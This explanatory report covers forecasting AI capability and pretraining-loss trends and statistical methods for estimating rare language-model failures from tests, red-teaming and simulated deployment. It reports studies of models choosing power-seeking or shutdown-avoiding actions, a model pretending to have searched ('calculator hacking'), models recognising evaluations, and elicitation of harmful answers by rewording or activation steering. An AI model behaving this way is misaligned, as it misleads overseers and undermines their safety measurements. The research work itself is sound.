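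Earlier forecasts would have missed by more. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the index, the best score has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. If the newer rate is 16.6 points a year, the older rate was about 8.7, so a two-year forecast made just before the change would have been about 16 points too low, which is more than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

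Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best on three of four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The pair describes past data well, but a forecaster in 2023 couldn't have drawn the line for reasoning models because there were none yet.

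Averages over companies can also mislead. nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, possibly for the same reason, and it would be a mistake to expect the industry's speed to keep doubling. This is plausible but not established, because the data for each company are sparse.

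### A trend that broke in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The losses are in natural-logarithm units, and the index is Anthropic's version.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
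| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

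A forecast that extended the earlier trend from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 would have put the loss at about 0.84 by November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was already at 0.761, a level the earlier trend would not have reached until about 2030.

This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, not time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, and without that plot nobody outside OpenAI can check the laws against these models. But an acceleration is harder to explain under a power law, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. Either OpenAI began to increase computation much faster, or its data and methods improved, or both.

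gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep part of the curve would then be a backlog clearing, helped by computing power that OpenAI had not yet been able to use.

Some of the change might come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI had little held-out data. Ord also noted that newer models train more heavily on code, which OpenAI used for the test. This second objection looks weaker, because Ivanov got similar results for open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

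Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, then about 2.4 times as fast between April and November 2026, from 0.250 to 0.225. Progress in pretraining therefore seems to have sped up at both companies, but the sevenfold speedup may be specific to OpenAI.

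According to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in test scores, as measured by the capabilities index. The index rose 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. It had already risen about 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were almost the same. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the forecast has to be updated for each new round of post-training, and it would become less reliable if regulators capped the loss. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that developers could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they end the training run.

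OpenAI has also linked particular abilities to particular losses. It says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI made the first statement after the results were known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

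The second is a real forecast, although "transformative" is too vague to score easily. Its timing depends on which trend continues. At the pace since February, OpenAI would go from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, reaching those levels would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. If gw is right about the backlog, the next few models should improve at a pace somewhere between these two.

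## How can failures too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

A failure that happens once in 100,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a 1,000-question test. At 100 million queries a day, the same failure happens about 1,000 times daily. Forecasts of average scores are too imprecise to estimate a rate this low.

### What a clean test rules out

If a failure has probability $p$ on each query and the queries are independent, a test of $n$ queries shows no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5 percent of the time follows from

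$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of $n$ queries produces no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 queries without a failure. The lower bound stays at zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a test with no failures can't show that the failure ever happens.

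In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests. The table gives the chance that a test finds no failures. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight tests Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts (%) | 2,100 prompts (%) | 10,000 prompts (%) | 100,000 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
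| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

A clean AdvBench run is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100 and almost no evidence about one in 10,000.

Test prompts are rarely independent, because test writers often produce many of them from one template. If each template yields $m$ prompts whose results have correlation $\rho$, a test of $n$ prompts gives roughly as much information as $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,900. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering when a bound will be published.

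### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in 5,000 without ever having produced a bad answer. Their method has four steps:

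1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a test of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score at least $\psi$.
4. For a deployment with $n$ queries, find the score that only one query in $n$ should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

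The last step gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

where $a$ is negative and $p_n$ is the forecast for the worst of the $n$ queries. (The paper prints the first equation with the sign of $b$ reversed.) It follows that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of $p_n$ by the same fraction.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 percent, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 percent. A developer who had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

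The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern applies. They support this choice by analogy with the scaling laws for training, so the real evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

They tested whether Claude models would give information about making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether the models would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. Most forecasts extrapolated from 100–1,000 queries to 10,000–90,000, a range of up to three orders of magnitude. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top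 ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous substances | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |
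| Worst query, multiple-choice actions | 0.05 in probability | 0.12 in probability |

The tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86 percent within a factor of ten. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the tail method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

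Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes little compute. A real answer could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of when the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

The forecasts depend on only ten points, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Forecasting for a billion queries would also require extending the line about four orders of magnitude beyond the largest worst-query test. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but nobody has checked it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that its worst case is easier to forecast.

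### Making the failure more common, then correcting for it

Measuring elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples to 74 percent of them.

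Importance sampling needs far fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to produce a less safe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely it was under the original:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and each harmful answer is a thousand times as likely under it as under the original model. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will then be harmful. Each is weighted by 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is about 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95 percent of the time.

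The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It can also underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

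These methods estimate the probability of failure for one exact query, and that probability may be very different for a similar query. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 19 percent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures by gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, samples those more often and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Compared with uniform sampling, it reduced the number of runs needed by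 a factor that was usually between one and 17 but reached 156.

On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9 percent when each took a majority vote of 16 answers. Their estimated failure rates were 0.025, 0.033 and 0.061 percent, a difference that an ordinary test would not have shown. The method needs some failures from uniform sampling to learn from, so it doesn't help with a failure that never appears in the early rounds.

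A model's internals may contain information about a failure that has never appeared. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied how often small models would rank a particular rare token first. One method recorded the models' scores for possible next tokens on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution, and extrapolated to how often the rare token would rank first. Importance sampling over inputs did better, and both methods beat plain sampling. A single token is much easier to define than a harmful answer or a wrong business decision, so these results don't show that the methods would work for complex failures.

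### Why finding a failure doesn't give its frequency

Red-teamers are people or programs that deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. A successful search proves that a failure is possible and supplies an example to fix. It doesn't show how often users will trigger the failure, because red-teamers favour unusual inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that red-teamers can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching among the wrong kinds of prompt.

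A search that finds nothing is evidence only if it would probably have found the failure in a model that has it. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. By Kaur's formula, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of both, an unsuccessful one leaves those odds unchanged. A campaign of 100 prompts, each building on the last, counts as one trial, not 100.

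A search can estimate how often a failure occurs if the distribution of prompts is fixed in advance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Its method estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 10 percent of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens, and 10 percent of those produce more than 2,000, then 1 percent of all prompts produce more than 2,000. The method searches near the worst prompts at each stage, and can work with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But another model's token representations determine the prompts, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate the failure rate in real use.

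### Sampling from real use

OpenAI has a more direct way to get realistic queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. After each release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

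Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, and was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

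The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Realistic queries are therefore not enough if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones.

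The rule of three also limits this method. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as importance sampling does. But new features could cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

### Can developers list every way a model fails?

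If failures came in a limited number of types, a developer could list them and fix them one by one. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that this can work for a bounded use but not for language models in general. A bounded use, such as reviewing one kind of contract from one jurisdiction, has fixed tasks, users, tools, information sources and standards of success. Across all possible uses, new types of failure can keep appearing, so no finite set of fixes covers every type. The argument doesn't address how often failures occur, so the types left uncovered could still be very rare in total.

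For bounded uses, the evidence is that recorded failures fall into few categories. In one collection, the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets fall into 17 categories. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the growth rate they estimate, finding five more types requires examining about 15 times as many failures, and ten more requires about 220 times as many.

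The categories may be too broad to support this. In one set of programming problems, two labels covered 86 percent of failures, but one of them, "AssertionError", usually means only that the program gave a wrong result, which hundreds of different mistakes could cause. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has published a curve showing how many new types appear as researchers examine more failures.

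A developer with a log of failures could use Turing's method for estimating missing facts to predict what share of future failures will be of a new type. If 10 of 200 logged failures are the only examples of their type, about 5 percent of future failures in the same use should be of a type not yet in the log.

### When the test differs from real use

A bound from a test applies only to queries like those in the test. A model could pass every prompt in AdvBench but fail on most real requests, and the $3/n$ formula would not reflect those failures. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts' average word similarity was 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that the test prompts differ from what real attackers write.

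Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38 percent of those from real traffic. These judgments came from separate copies of the model that were asked to look for signs of a test, so they don't prove that the copy taking the test recognised it or changed its behaviour. But in tests of alignment, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic. If recognition does change a model's behaviour, a larger test only gives a more precise measure of how the model behaves when tested. Simulated deployments came much closer to real traffic on all these measures.

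### What a developer could justifiably report

Suppose a developer draws 30,000 independent conversations at random from last month's traffic, generates one new answer to each, and finds no failures. The developer could report with 95 percent confidence that the rate of detected failures in such traffic is below one in 10,000. If checks show that the grader misses one failure in five, the bound on all failures rises to one in 8,000. At 100 million queries a day, that allows up to 12,500 failures a day, so it would be misleading to report only that no failures were observed.

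The report should also give the exact number of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and how similar the prompts were. These details are often missing. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per answer.

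A tail forecast can go further than the bound, but the developer should label it as a forecast and say how far it extrapolates and how wrong earlier forecasts were. The developer should report red-teaming results separately, along with how often the same procedure finds the failure in a model known to have it. If the rate that matters is too low for any affordable test to measure, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence for safety.
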